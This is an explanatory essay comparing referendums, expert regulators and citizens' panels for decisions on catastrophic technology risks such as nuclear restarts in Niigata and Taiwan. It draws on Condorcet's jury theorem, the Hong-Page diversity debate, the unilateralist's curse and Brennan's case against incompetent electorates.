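# Referendums, expert bodies and public trust in decisions about catastrophic technology risk

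## The ways a society can decide about a dangerous technology

Nuclear reactors, nuclear weapons, genetically engineered organisms, laboratory work on dangerous pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence all carry some risk of killing very large numbers of people or doing irreversible damage. In most countries elected governments decide whether to allow them, usually on the advice of specialists. Some critics of this arrangement want the whole electorate to vote on such questions, others want specialists to settle them, and others favour panels of ordinary residents picked by lottery. Public trust is part of the dispute because a decision that people distrust may not survive, and because the way a government reaches a decision can itself raise or lower trust.

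### One reactor, three procedures

Unit 6 of the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear power plant is in Niigata Prefecture, about 220 kilometres north-west of Tokyo. The utility TEPCO owns the plant and also ran Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down in March 2011. Unit 6 began commercial operation in 1996 and had been idle since March 2012. According to World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor*, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority gave TEPCO permission to restart it in December 2017. Another eight years passed before operators withdrew the control rods to start the reactor. One question still open after the regulator gave permission was who should give the final consent.

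A society can put the decision to a referendum. Austria did so in 1978, and its voters kept a finished nuclear reactor from ever starting. In April 2025, the assembly of Niigata Prefecture in Japan debated an ordinance to hold a referendum on restarting a nuclear plant. The vote would have cost an estimated 800 million yen or more (about $5.6 million). According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, members of the Liberal Democratic Party argued that the restart called for a complex evaluation beyond the scope of a yes-or-no vote. Supporters replied that a referendum would supplement representative democracy on a matter that deeply affected local people. The assembly rejected the ordinance.

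Specialists can also make the decision themselves. At Vogtle 3, a new reactor in the US state of Georgia, the operating company completed the inspections, tests and analyses that its licence required. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission checked independently that the company had built the plant properly, and in August 2022 it announced that the company could load fuel and begin operation (NRC 2022). Georgia's voters and legislators did not have to approve that last step.

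For a citizens' panel on Unit 6, the prefecture would have written to several thousand randomly chosen households and drawn perhaps a hundred people from those who accepted, so that the group matched Niigata in age, sex, education and distance from the plant. Over several weekends, the panel would have heard from the regulator's engineers, TEPCO, evacuation planners and opponents of the restart, discussed the issue in small groups with a neutral facilitator, and written a report. The report could have given a conditional answer, such as restarting the reactor only after the evacuation roads were widened. The governor would then have had to decide how to respond.

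In the end, elected politicians gave the consent. Governor Hideyo Hanazumi approved the restart in November 2025 and asked the assembly for a vote of confidence, after indicating that he would step down if he lost (Argus Media, *Japan's Niigata assembly backs Tepco's nuclear return*, 2025). He won on 22 December. The reactor started up in January 2026. It returned to commercial service on 16 April (Dalton, *Japan's Kashiwazaki Kariwa-6 Resumes Commercial Operation After More Than 14 Years Offline*, 2026).

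### What makes a risk catastrophic

Catastrophic technology risk is the chance that a technology causes mass death or lasting damage on a national or global scale. Cars kill many people, but a few at a time and every day, so insurers can price the danger and governments can test whether a speed limit reduces deaths. Neither method works well for a reactor meltdown or an escaped pathogen.

Technological catastrophes are rare, so there is little evidence about them. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, describes how the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues called in the 1970s for a voluntary halt to some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Nobody had shown that the experiments caused harm, but Berg later recalled that "there were also no data absolving the planned experiments of any risk". Anyone judging such dangers has to rely on models, near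 misses and analogies, which competent people can interpret very differently.

The damage may also be permanent. About 160,000 people fled from Fukushima, and some areas remain unlivable fifteen years later (Yamaguchi, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, Associated Press, 2026). Sundaram points out that even the best-funded insurer could not pay out after human extinction. A society therefore cannot count on learning about these technologies from its mistakes, as it does with road safety.

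Decisions about a dangerous technology also affect people who have no say in them. A single reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa could raise the Tokyo area's electricity supply by 2 per cent, according to Oelofse (2025), in *Japan to restart world's largest nuclear power plant*, but the people who would have to flee an accident live in Niigata. Later generations inherit the spent fuel, and Yamaguchi writes that Japan has no viable plan for disposing of it permanently. The all-affected principle in political theory holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. This is hard to achieve here because a vote in Niigata leaves out the neighbouring prefectures, a national vote lets distant cities outvote the people near the plant, and neither includes anyone not yet born. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would affect everyone.

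### Kinds of referendum

A referendum is a vote of the whole electorate on a specific question. Most often, a government or parliament chooses to hold one. Taiwan's legislature did so in 2025 on restarting the recently closed Maanshan nuclear plant, and an independent election commission then checked whether the proposal complied with the law (World Nuclear News, *Date set for Taiwan referendum on nuclear restart*). A constitution or statute can also require a referendum. About half of all countries have such a rule, typically for constitutional amendments (Bulmer 2017, *Direct Democracy*, a primer for constitution writers from the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA).

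Citizens can also force a vote by collecting signatures. Switzerland has two ways of doing this, which International IDEA's handbook *Direct Democracy* dates to 1874 and 1891. The 1874 rule lets citizens challenge a law that parliament has already passed. The 1891 rule created the popular initiative, a referendum on a proposal that citizens put on the ballot. Opponents of nuclear power could use the 1874 rule to block a law that favours reactors, or use an initiative to propose a ban that has never had majority support in parliament. The number of signatures required affects who can use these rules. California requires more than half a million for some proposals, and Bulmer notes the complaint that only rich and well-organised groups can afford to pay professionals to gather them.

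A referendum may be legally binding or only advisory. Governments rarely want to defy a clear majority, and both Bulmer and a Council of Europe paper (2018) find that politicians usually treat advisory votes as binding. But Swedish voters rejected a switch to driving on the right in 1955, and parliament approved it in 1963 without holding another referendum.

The kind of proposal put to voters matters at least as much. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, separates votes on a finished legal text from votes on a principle. Under its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022), a yes to a finished text in a binding vote enacts it, but after a yes to a principle, parliament still has to write the law. On 28 November 2026, Taiwan's voters approved a principle, the abolition of the island's "nuclear-free homeland" policy. Joule Post's *Taiwan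 Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026) notes that the proposal named no reactor and set no restart date. Its wording, given in full in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026), also described nuclear power as a way to "revitalise the economy", which is hard to reconcile with the Venice Commission's rule that a question must not suggest its own answer.

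### What an approval threshold does

Many countries add an approval threshold to referendums, so a majority counts only if turnout, or the majority's share of the electorate, reaches a set minimum. This is meant to stop a small, passionate group from deciding for everyone else when most people don't vote.

A minimum turnout rule can reward a proposal's opponents for not voting. The Venice Commission gives an example in which 48 per cent of the electorate favour a proposal, 5 per cent oppose it and 47 per cent do not intend to vote. If the law requires a turnout of half the electorate, the opponents lose by voting, because they raise turnout to 53 per cent. If they stay at home, turnout is only 48 per cent and the proposal fails.

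Taiwan uses the other form, which requires yes votes from at least a quarter of the electorate. In August 2025 its voters decided whether Maanshan should continue to operate. IFES (2025), which compiles election results, records 4,341,432 votes in favour and 1,511,693 against, or 74 per cent to 26. The proposal still failed because it needed 5,000,523 yes votes (Lee, 2025, *Referendum on extending No. 3 nuclear power plant operation defeated*). Fifteen months later the proposal to end the nuclear-free policy won a smaller share, about 62 per cent, but passed easily, with 7,434,677 yes votes against a threshold of 5,000,959.

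Turnout made the difference, rising from 29.53 per cent to 62.79 per cent. Joule Post attributes the rise to a change in the law that let the second vote share a day with local elections. The questions were not identical, and opinion may have shifted between the votes. Still, the winning side had a smaller majority than the losing side had in the other vote, which is a good reason to check the date and the threshold before treating any referendum result as the will of the people. The Venice Commission advises against thresholds in general, and accepts a minimum share of the electorate only for matters of fundamental constitutional importance.

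### Expert bodies, citizens' panels and the governments they advise

In an expert-led process, specialists make the decision, either formally or in practice. They may sit on an advisory committee, which studies a question and reports to whoever appointed it. Niigata's technical committee had this role and delivered its final report on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa before the assembly debate. A commission of inquiry, usually set up after an accident or controversy, takes evidence, publishes its findings and dissolves, as the one Japan's parliament created after Fukushima did. An independent regulator is a permanent body with legal power to grant, refuse or withdraw a licence.

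Scientists have occasionally acted before any government did. Berg's call for a halt led to a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, where molecular biologists agreed on safety rules for experiments with recombined DNA. Those rules became the basis for much of the later regulation in the United States and elsewhere. Sundaram counts about 150 molecular biologists, a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist at the meeting, and notes that the agenda left out both biological warfare and gene therapy. The choice of experts can therefore also determine which dangers get discussed.

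A citizens' panel is a group of residents, chosen by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and report their views. The smallest are citizens' juries, with one or two dozen members who meet for a few days. Citizens' assemblies often have around a hundred members and run over several weekends. In a deliberative poll, a few hundred people answer a questionnaire, spend a weekend with briefing papers and experts, and answer it again, so that the organisers can measure how opinions changed. The participants need not agree. These panels normally only advise, and a government may ignore their advice.

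Elected governments have a role in all of these methods. In the member states of the Council of Europe, the Venice Commission writes, representative bodies ordinarily make decisions, while referendums and citizens' assemblies complement them. A minister who receives expert advice may adopt it, reject it or turn it into a bill for parliament. Parliament may also write a general rule in advance and leave a regulator to apply it.

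Taiwan shows how these routes can run side by side, which makes it hard to say exactly when a society decided. In May 2025 the legislature changed the law so that a nuclear plant could apply to run for 60 years instead of 40. The referendum on the Maanshan plant failed that August, but the amendment stood. The state utility Taipower applied for a new licence in March 2026, and the Nuclear Safety Commission reviewed the plan, inspected the site and took comments from residents. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026) reported the end of that review in September, two months before voters approved the change of policy. Further safety inspections were still to come, and the economy minister had said the plant might run again as soon as 2028.

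### Estimating a risk and accepting it

A risk estimate judges how likely a harm is and how large it would be. An acceptability judgement is about whether the risk is worth taking, for whom and in exchange for what. Taiwan's 2025 ballot was meant to separate the two, with engineers estimating the danger and the public saying whether it wanted the plant. Voters were asked whether the Maanshan nuclear plant should continue operating once, in Lee's translation, "the competent authority has confirmed that there are no safety concerns".

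The technical and political questions overlap. Opponents pointed out that the Maanshan nuclear plant lies near a geological fault, and every reactor carries some risk. An official who reports "no safety concerns" has therefore already judged that some level of risk is small enough to accept. Voters can hardly weigh cheap electricity against an accident without some idea of how likely the accident is.

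People's willingness to rely on an institution (trust) can also differ from whether it deserves that reliance (trustworthiness). Japan's regulator had declared the Niigata reactors safe, yet in a survey published in October 2025, which Oelofse cites, 60 per cent of residents thought that the conditions for a restart were unmet and nearly 70 per cent worried about TEPCO running the plant. Those figures measure trust. Judging whether TEPCO had become a safer operator since Fukushima would require looking at inspections, staff and equipment. The survey cannot show whether the residents were too suspicious or the regulator too easily satisfied. A campaign that raised confidence in TEPCO without improving the company would have left Niigata worse protected.

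### Where the three positions part

Supporters of referendums argue that a danger on this scale requires the consent of the people who will live with it, and that representatives cannot consent for them. Supporters of expert bodies respond that a mistake may be irreversible, so the people best able to foresee one should decide. Supporters of citizens' panels argue that ordinary people can judge well if they have time and evidence. They say that referendum campaigns seldom provide these, and that expert committees never ask for the public's judgment.

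The three camps disagree partly about who judges better. Evidence can help here, because voters and experts have both made forecasts and choices about dangerous technologies, and enough time has passed to see how some of them turned out. Whose consent is needed is a moral question that a record of good forecasts could not answer alone. People can also dispute which decisions last, since a later parliament can reverse a popular vote and a new minister can drop a committee's advice. Finally, the camps disagree about whether people trust a decision because they were asked, because it keeps them safe, or because people like them helped make it.

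## The case for letting the public decide by vote

Supporters of a public vote on dangerous technologies argue that nobody may expose people to grave danger without their consent, that large groups can judge better than small ones, and that voters restrain leaders who gain from taking risks. A person could accept one of these arguments and reject the others. For example, voters might have the right to refuse a reactor even if they know little about reactors.

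### Consent to danger

The consent argument borrows from medical ethics. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult without permission wrongs the patient even if the operation goes well. Applied to technology, the argument has four steps:

1. Exposing people to grave danger without their consent wrongs them, whether or not the harm ever comes.
2. A technology that could cause mass death exposes the whole population to grave danger.
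3. Electing a government does not amount to consenting to that danger.
4. A referendum asks people about the danger itself, so a government should hold one before it allows the technology.

Campaigners who want public buy-in before anyone builds superintelligent AI reason in much the same way.

The economist Matsusaka (2025), a prominent defender of referendums, gives a reason to accept the third step. Each candidate takes positions on many issues, and a voter who dislikes one of those positions may find no rival who is better overall. Someone who votes for a pro-nuclear governor because of her tax policy has not agreed to a reactor. A referendum lets voters decide a single issue separately.

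The first step is harder to defend. Every driver exposes pedestrians to a small risk of death without asking them, and few people think driving wrongs anyone. Defenders of the argument therefore limit it to grave dangers. But for any one resident, a nuclear reactor may be less dangerous than the road outside. The reactor's danger is grave because many people could die together or lose their land for good, and the surgeon's duty to ask permission is unrelated to either possibility.

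The fourth step has a bigger problem, because a patient's consent covers only that patient. In Taiwan's referendum of 28 November 2026, about 62 per cent of voters backed an end to the nuclear-free policy and about 38 per cent opposed it. The opponents did not consent, and the agreement of 62 patients would not allow a surgeon to operate on 38 others. Real consent would require unanimity, which would let any resident stop a power station. Refusing the power station would not solve the problem either, because it might expose people to coal smoke or power cuts that they had not consented to.

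Defenders of referendums can reply that the losers consented to the procedure, or at least had an equal say in it. This is a good argument that referendums are fair, but a parliament elected on equal terms can also claim to be fair. A referendum's remaining advantage is that it gives each citizen an equal say on this particular danger.

### Foreigners and people not yet born

Giving citizens an equal say does not help people who have no vote. The all-affected principle would give a vote to everyone affected by a decision, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin examined its implications in his 2007 paper *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. He began with the problem that a democracy cannot decide by vote who belongs to the electorate, because somebody would first have to decide who may take part in that vote. The all-affected principle seems to solve this, but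 who is affected depends on the result. A country's neighbours face a new danger if it votes to build a reactor near its border, but they may not if it votes no. Officials would need to know the outcome before they could draw up the list of voters.

Goodin concluded that the list of voters would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Since a government could put almost anything on the agenda, nearly everyone in the world would get a vote on nearly everything. He recognised that this was far from any existing institution, and considered a fallback in which countries compensate the outsiders they harm. Compensation is reasonable for harms like river pollution, but it would work poorly after an engineered pandemic because the dead cannot collect it and the country responsible may be unable to pay.

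Some critics of the principle reply that affected people are owed consideration, but not necessarily a vote. In their view, a government would have to consult its neighbours and justify its decision to them. Others would give votes only to people who must obey the resulting law, which keeps electorates manageable but leaves out a town just across the border from a reactor. A third reply is to weight votes by what each person stands to lose. That would help people who live beside a plant, but somebody would have to estimate the danger before the vote to set the weights, and the two sides often disagree about the danger.

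None of these replies gives a vote to people not yet born. A country could appoint a trustee to speak for them, but the trustee would be an official using personal judgment, which is what supporters of referendums wanted to avoid.

### Supermajorities and votes that can only block

Voting rules can partly protect people who lose or who cannot take part. A supermajority rule requires a larger share of the votes cast than a simple majority, such as the 60 per cent Florida requires for constitutional amendments. An approval threshold instead depends on turnout or the whole electorate. The 62 per cent vote in Taiwan's 2026 referendum would have met Florida's standard but not a two-thirds rule.

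A supermajority rule protects whatever already exists. If 60 per cent must agree before anything changes, 41 per cent can keep a dangerous old plant open as well as block a new one. To serve the purpose of consent, the rule must require a supermajority to expose people to a danger but only an ordinary majority to remove it. Politicians also have an interest in where the threshold is set. Matsusaka accepts that there is a principled case for supermajorities on constitutional amendments, but describes how Ohio's legislature tried in 2023 to raise its threshold to 60 per cent just before an expected vote on abortion. Ohio's voters rejected the change.

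A vote that can only block is closer to the original idea of consent. Switzerland's 1874 rule on challenges to new laws works this way, and about half of the American states have either a similar veto referendum or the popular initiative. Under such a rule, a new technology would need approval from the regulator and parliament, and the public could still refuse it. People who are denied a benefit usually have a weaker complaint than people exposed to a danger against their will. The exception is a technology that saves lives, such as a genetically engineered vaccine, because blocking it also leaves people in danger.

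### Voters as a check on people who gain from risk

According to the argument about elites, a company that builds a dangerous technology keeps much of the profit and a minister may gain prestige or a military advantage, but most of the people an accident would kill get none of these benefits. Companies can also influence ministers in ways that do not work on millions of voters. A public vote should therefore stop some risks that officials would accept for bad reasons.

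Matsusaka has developed this argument furthest, although he writes about public policy in general, not catastrophic technology risk. He argues that interest groups can lobby elected officials, give to their campaigns and find jobs for their relatives, but that none of these methods works on a mass electorate. He adds that the mere possibility of a popular initiative can change what legislators do, because they would rather compromise than provoke one.

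An obvious objection to deciding by vote is that companies can buy advertising. Campaigns over Californian ballot measures cost $4.2 billion between 2000 and 2020, and corporations paid $2.0 billion of that. Matsusaka replies that the same companies are powerful in legislatures, so their influence on votes should be compared with their influence there. He cites his own study of every business-related state initiative in more than a century, which found far more proposals against business interests than for them. But a count of proposals does not show who won. In 2020, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies put $205 million into a successful Californian initiative that let them treat drivers as independent contractors. Labour unions raised $19 million against it. A firm that expected to earn billions from a dangerous technology could afford a similar campaign.

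Public finance provides better evidence that voters restrain governments. According to ProMarket, an online publication on economics and politics, Matsusaka reports that governments spend about 8 per cent less, by median estimates, where voters must approve new borrowing or spending. He infers that representatives now spend more than voters want, although the opposite was true in the early twentieth century. Spending is a good test of whether governments and voters differ, but people see its effects every year and have had little such experience with reactor accidents or escaped viruses.

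Matsusaka concedes that most voters know few details of the measures they vote on, but he thinks they can rely on endorsements. A voter who cares about forests need not read a forestry bill if she knows whether the Sierra Club, an environmental group, supports it. In a vote on a risky technology, this works only if some group she trusts understands the technology. With a new kind of pathogen research, the only people who understand it may be the ones who want to do it.

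In democracy.community's *Don't fear the voter*, an interview given during the COVID-19 pandemic, he said that some problems are too urgent for a vote and others too technical. He wanted experts to handle the technical decisions but thought it dangerous when they began to make decisions about values. In this dispute, that would mean specialists estimate the risk and voters judge whether it is acceptable.

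The United States has never held a national referendum. Matsusaka would start with advisory votes on important issues, called by Congress. *10% more democracy?* (2020), a Marginal Revolution blog post on his book *Let the People Rule*, lists bolder proposals from the book, including binding votes that citizens could demand by petition. The post also raises the question of whether referendums would calm populist anger or feed it. Matsusaka writes that researchers have not yet established the answer.

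He calls the evidence on minorities limited and mixed. One study found that voters from racial and ethnic minorities were on the winning side of ballot measures as often as white voters. But most of this research concerns race, language and sexual orientation. The minority that matters most in a nuclear referendum may be the few thousand people who live next to the plant and can be outvoted every time.

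### Cremer and Kemp on democratising risk

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge institutes that study human extinction and global catastrophe, made all three arguments about these dangers. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticised their own field, arguing that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated it. The approach combines transhumanism (there is value in humans becoming something more than human), total utilitarianism (the right act produces the most well-being in total) and strong longtermism (effects on the far future should often decide what people do now). Its original definition of existential catastrophe includes both a world that dies in a nuclear war and a world that lives peacefully for a billion years without much new technology. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would agree with that definition.

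Cremer and Kemp feared that a government might use arguments from the study of existential risk, a field that had begun to advise governments, to justify mass surveillance or a dangerous technology. One such argument is a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who supposed a 1 per cent chance that 10^54 people will exist in the future. Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth more than saving a billion lives today. If future people count in this way, they outweigh any living electorate, and anyone who claims to speak for them could use the argument to justify overruling voters.

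Cremer and Kemp (2024), in the book version of *Democratising Risk*, argue for democracy for three reasons. First, the future of humanity is a communal project, so anyone who wants to exclude some people's views needs a compelling argument. Second, diverse groups make better judgments, a claim they take from the political theorist Hélène Landemore. Third, democracy limits harm, because voters are unlikely to tolerate a policy that could kill a large share of them.

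To support the last point, they write that citizens "often show a significant risk aversion in comparison to their government". They cite surveys that found little public support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change. They also note a common complaint that the public is far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. The contrast with governments is sharpest for nuclear weapons, since the United States lets the president alone order a nuclear attack.

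This evidence does not fully support the claim. Cremer and Kemp warn that surveys are hard to interpret, and respondents don't face the consequences of their answers as a government does of its choices. People who oppose nuclear power are being cautious about reactors, but not necessarily about the climate. The argument from self-interest also covers only dangers that voters expect to face themselves, so it gives them no reason to reject a technology that would harm only people abroad or in the twenty-third century.

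Cremer and Kemp argue for combining referendums with deliberation. Following Landemore, they define democracy as a procedure that includes both deliberation and a way of adding up preferences, such as majority voting. Deliberative assemblies would first consider proposals to reduce catastrophic risks, which would then "await the approval of a wider pool of ordinary citizens". A yes-or-no ballot after a few weeks of television advertising would meet only the voting part of their definition.

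### Condorcet's jury theorem

The claim that large groups judge well has a mathematical basis. In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet considered a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the modern form of his result. If every voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the majority is more likely to be right the more people vote, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

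For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is the sum, over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. Take 1,001 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time. On average about 510.5 of them vote correctly, and a majority needs 501. Chance typically moves the total up or down by about 16 votes (the standard deviation), so a lead of ten is fairly safe but not very. The majority is right about 74 per cent of the time. With 10,001 such voters, it is right about 98 per cent of the time.

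The theorem also works in reverse, because a larger electorate magnifies whatever tendency its members have. If each of the 1,001 voters is right only 49 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 26 per cent of the time, and with 10,001 voters this falls to about 2 per cent. The theorem does not always favour a crowd over a committee. If 11 independent specialists are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 92 per cent of the time, more often than the 1,001 voters in the earlier example but less often than the 10,001.

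These figures assume that voters make their mistakes independently, and in a national vote they do not. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other in the polling booth, but they have still read the same newspapers and heard the same official assurances. Suppose the available evidence points the right way 60 per cent of the time, and each voter is then right with probability 0.65. The other 40 per cent of the time the evidence is misleading, and each voter is right with probability 0.3. Each voter is still right 51 per cent of the time overall (0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.51). But the majority is now right only about 60 per cent of the time, and adding ten million voters does not help, because when the evidence is misleading, the majority of nearly any large group of these voters will be wrong.

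The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that allows for this. Larger groups still do better in their version, but even a huge group can be only as reliable as the evidence its members share. This is a serious limit for catastrophic technology risk, because there are few past accidents to learn from and the main evidence may come from the developer. The limit also applies to expert committees, because specialists share evidence and training.

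Condorcet's theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. There is a correct answer to how large a risk is, even if nobody knows it yet, but philosophers disagree about whether there is one to whether that risk is acceptable. If there is none, the theorem gives no reason to hold a vote, although a vote could still be the fairest way to decide.

Adding voters who know less than those already in the group can also make its decisions worse. One response is to let only the competent vote. The philosopher David Estlund objects that nobody can identify the competent beyond reasonable doubt, so the people left out could fairly refuse to be ruled by the rest.

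### The dispute over diversity and ability

Cremer and Kemp rely on a more recent result. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, reported that a team picked at random could beat a team of the best individual performers. Their evidence was a computer simulation and a theorem.

In the simulation, 2,000 positions lie in a circle, each with a value, and the task is to find the highest. Each problem solver is a list of three different numbers from 1 to 20. It uses each number in turn to check the position that many places ahead, moves there if the value is higher, and stops when none of the three leads to a higher value. Hong and Page compared a team of the ten best of the 6,840 possible solvers with a team of ten chosen at random, and found that the random team reached higher values.

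The usual explanation is that the best solvers are too alike. When the mathematician Abigail Thompson repeated the simulation, six of her ten best solvers used a step of 10, and three had the same numbers in a different order. Solvers like these tend to get stuck in the same places, so putting them on a team together helps little.

Álvaro Romaniega's critique illustrates the theorem with four possible solutions, A, B, C and D, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. One solver can only improve A to B and C to D. Another can only improve B to C. The first solver does better on average when each works alone. But starting from A, a team of copies of the first solver stops at B, while the two different solvers together go from A to B to C to D.

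Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argued that the "diversity trumps ability" theorem shows little more than that a team containing the best solver and several different ones beats a team of copies of the best solver. The theorem's proof requires unlimited identical copies of each solver. She imagined six solvers, one for each face of a die, with each throw adding a solver to the team. A team chosen by 50 throws almost certainly includes all six. If the die is thrown 10,000 times and only the 50 best solvers are kept, the team is 50 copies of the best one. Members of real committees are not identical, and they can divide the work, as ten people painting a house would.

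Thompson also challenged the explanation of the simulation's results. If diversity made the random teams successful, the most diverse teams possible should have done even better. She built such teams, and they did worse than the median of 200 random ones. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists had known about for decades.

Daniel Kuehn defended the result in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*. He called Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and thought she had misunderstood how social scientists use mathematics. But he found her point about randomness valuable. Samuli Reijula and Jaakko Kuorikoski replicated the models for *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and reached a conclusion more useful to anyone choosing a committee, that diversity may sometimes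 beat ability but these models do not provide reliable evidence of when.

Even if Hong and Page are right, their result is hard to apply to politics. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, lists the theorem's assumptions and criticises Landemore for applying it to democracy. The theorem assumes that all the solvers want the same outcome and that none ever makes a solution worse. People who disagree about a reactor often want different things, and some of their suggestions would make it more dangerous.

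The solvers also work in turn, each improving on what the last one found. Voters in a referendum cannot do this, because they can only accept or reject a text that somebody else has written. At most, the result supports discussion among varied people before a vote, not the vote itself.

### When each country votes on its own

A dangerous technology may be within the reach of several countries, each with its own electorate. Suppose that ten countries could each release a genetically engineered organism that would do the world more harm than good. Each holds a referendum, and each electorate wrongly approves the release with probability 0.1. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all ten refuse is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The probability that at least one approves is therefore

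1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

Even if each electorate is right 90 per cent of the time, the overall chance of wrongly releasing the organism is still about two in three. Reducing that chance to 10 per cent would require each electorate to be wrong only about 1 per cent of the time.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed this problem in general. In their model, every party wants what is best for all, but each estimates an action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic party therefore decides for everyone. If the action's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single party wrongly acts about 16 per cent of the time. With four parties, the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent.

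The unilateralist's curse has been described as the obverse of Condorcet's theorem. A majority vote lets people's errors cancel out within one electorate, but when several electorates can each act alone, the one that makes the largest error can determine the outcome for all of them. Better-informed voters would make each country's decision safer, but every additional country with the technology would still add to the danger. Ten parliaments or ten expert committees would have the same problem, so the curse is an argument against separate decisions, whoever makes them.

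Shared errors make a release less likely here. If all ten electorates trusted the same mistaken study, they would tend to be wrong together, and in the extreme case the chance of a release would fall from 0.65 to 0.1. But in that case, if one electorate approved it, all ten would. How much any of this matters also depends on how far the harm spreads. A reactor accident mostly hurts one country and its neighbours, while a pathogen or an altered climate affects everyone.

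Giving every country a veto creates the opposite problem. If the organism were beneficial and each electorate had a 0.1 probability of wrongly rejecting it, at least one would block it about 65 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution. Letting foreigners vote to block a technology would protect them from danger, but it would also stop more good technologies with each country that joined.

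Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote among the parties able to act. If release needed approval from six of the ten electorates, and their errors were independent, the probability of a wrong release would fall from 0.65 to about 0.00015. But the countries able to act would lean towards release, since those that thought the technology too dangerous may never have developed it. Bostrom and colleagues therefore consider giving a vote to everyone affected, which raises Goodin's difficulty again, and they leave the question open.

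A vote also requires informing the public, and sometimes publishing the information is itself dangerous. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and printed it because they thought secrecy kept nuclear policy out of the public's hands. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and all had kept it secret. No government could have held a referendum on whether to reveal the design without telling voters something about it.

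Some people doubt that acting alone is usually harmful. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on an online forum, quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history may not support their advice. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would probably have voted against doing so. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars deferred so much to authority that some rashness did them good. Scientists today win prizes for being first, so they may need less encouragement to be rash.

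## The case for leaving the decision to experts

Medical ethics also offers an argument against referendums. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan writes that forcing him to submit to the decisions of incompetent voters would be just as wrong as forcing him to be operated on by an incompetent surgeon. If he is right, a majority that votes to open a reactor or a pathogen laboratory may wrong the minority, even though everybody had an equal say.

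### Brennan on incompetent voters

Brennan's competence principle holds that when a decision can deprive people of life, liberty or property and they cannot escape it, competent people must make it in a competent way. If a jury convicts a defendant without paying attention to the trial, he argues, no government may enforce the verdict, even if it happens to be correct, because the jury exposed the defendant to an undue risk. The jurors' good record in other cases does not excuse them, since this defendant gains nothing from the care they took there.

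Brennan thinks most electorates fail this test. Writing in the New Statesman after Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union, he cited an Ipsos Mori poll from the month before. Leave voters believed that EU immigrants made up 20 per cent of the population and Remain voters believed 10 per cent, while the true figure was about 5 per cent. Both sides overestimated the figure, so a larger electorate would not have cancelled out the error. He concluded that referendums are "in general, terrible ideas", and that members of parliament know more and recognise that their decisions have real weight.

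Brennan's remedy is epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. One version keeps elections but bars people who fail a test of basic political knowledge from voting, and another gives extra weight to the votes of those who know more. David Estlund objects that knowing better does not entitle anyone to be in charge. A nutritionist who knows what a stranger ought to eat still has no right to force him to eat it. Brennan replies that he wants only to disqualify the incompetent, not to put experts in command. This answers Estlund, but it falls well short of justifying an expert commission, because a parliament or a citizens' panel that had heard the evidence could also meet Brennan's minimum standard.

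*Against Epistocracy*, a reply to Brennan's later book, argues that he never shows that experts know enough to avoid errors as damaging as those voters make. It cites the dogmatism common among politically knowledgeable people and the disagreements among social scientists. The objection is weaker against reactor engineers, who can check their models against working plants, than against anyone forecasting a disaster that has never happened.

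### Why studying a hard question does not pay

Voters may know little about a question because the likely benefit of learning about it doesn't justify the time. Economists call this rational ignorance. A single vote changes the result only if it makes or breaks a tie. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated that the average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. In the states where a vote was most likely to matter, the chance was about 1 in 10 million. If the right result is worth $10,000 to a voter, a 1 in 60 million chance of bringing it about is worth about a sixtieth of a cent, which is too little to justify a weekend of reading about reactor containment.

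Brennan compares the voter's situation to an exam for a class of 47 million people in which every student receives the average grade, so few would study. A commissioner has more reason to study the question. On a commission of 15, her vote decides the outcome about 21 per cent of the time if each of the other 14 members is equally likely to vote either way. She also has a professional reputation to lose.

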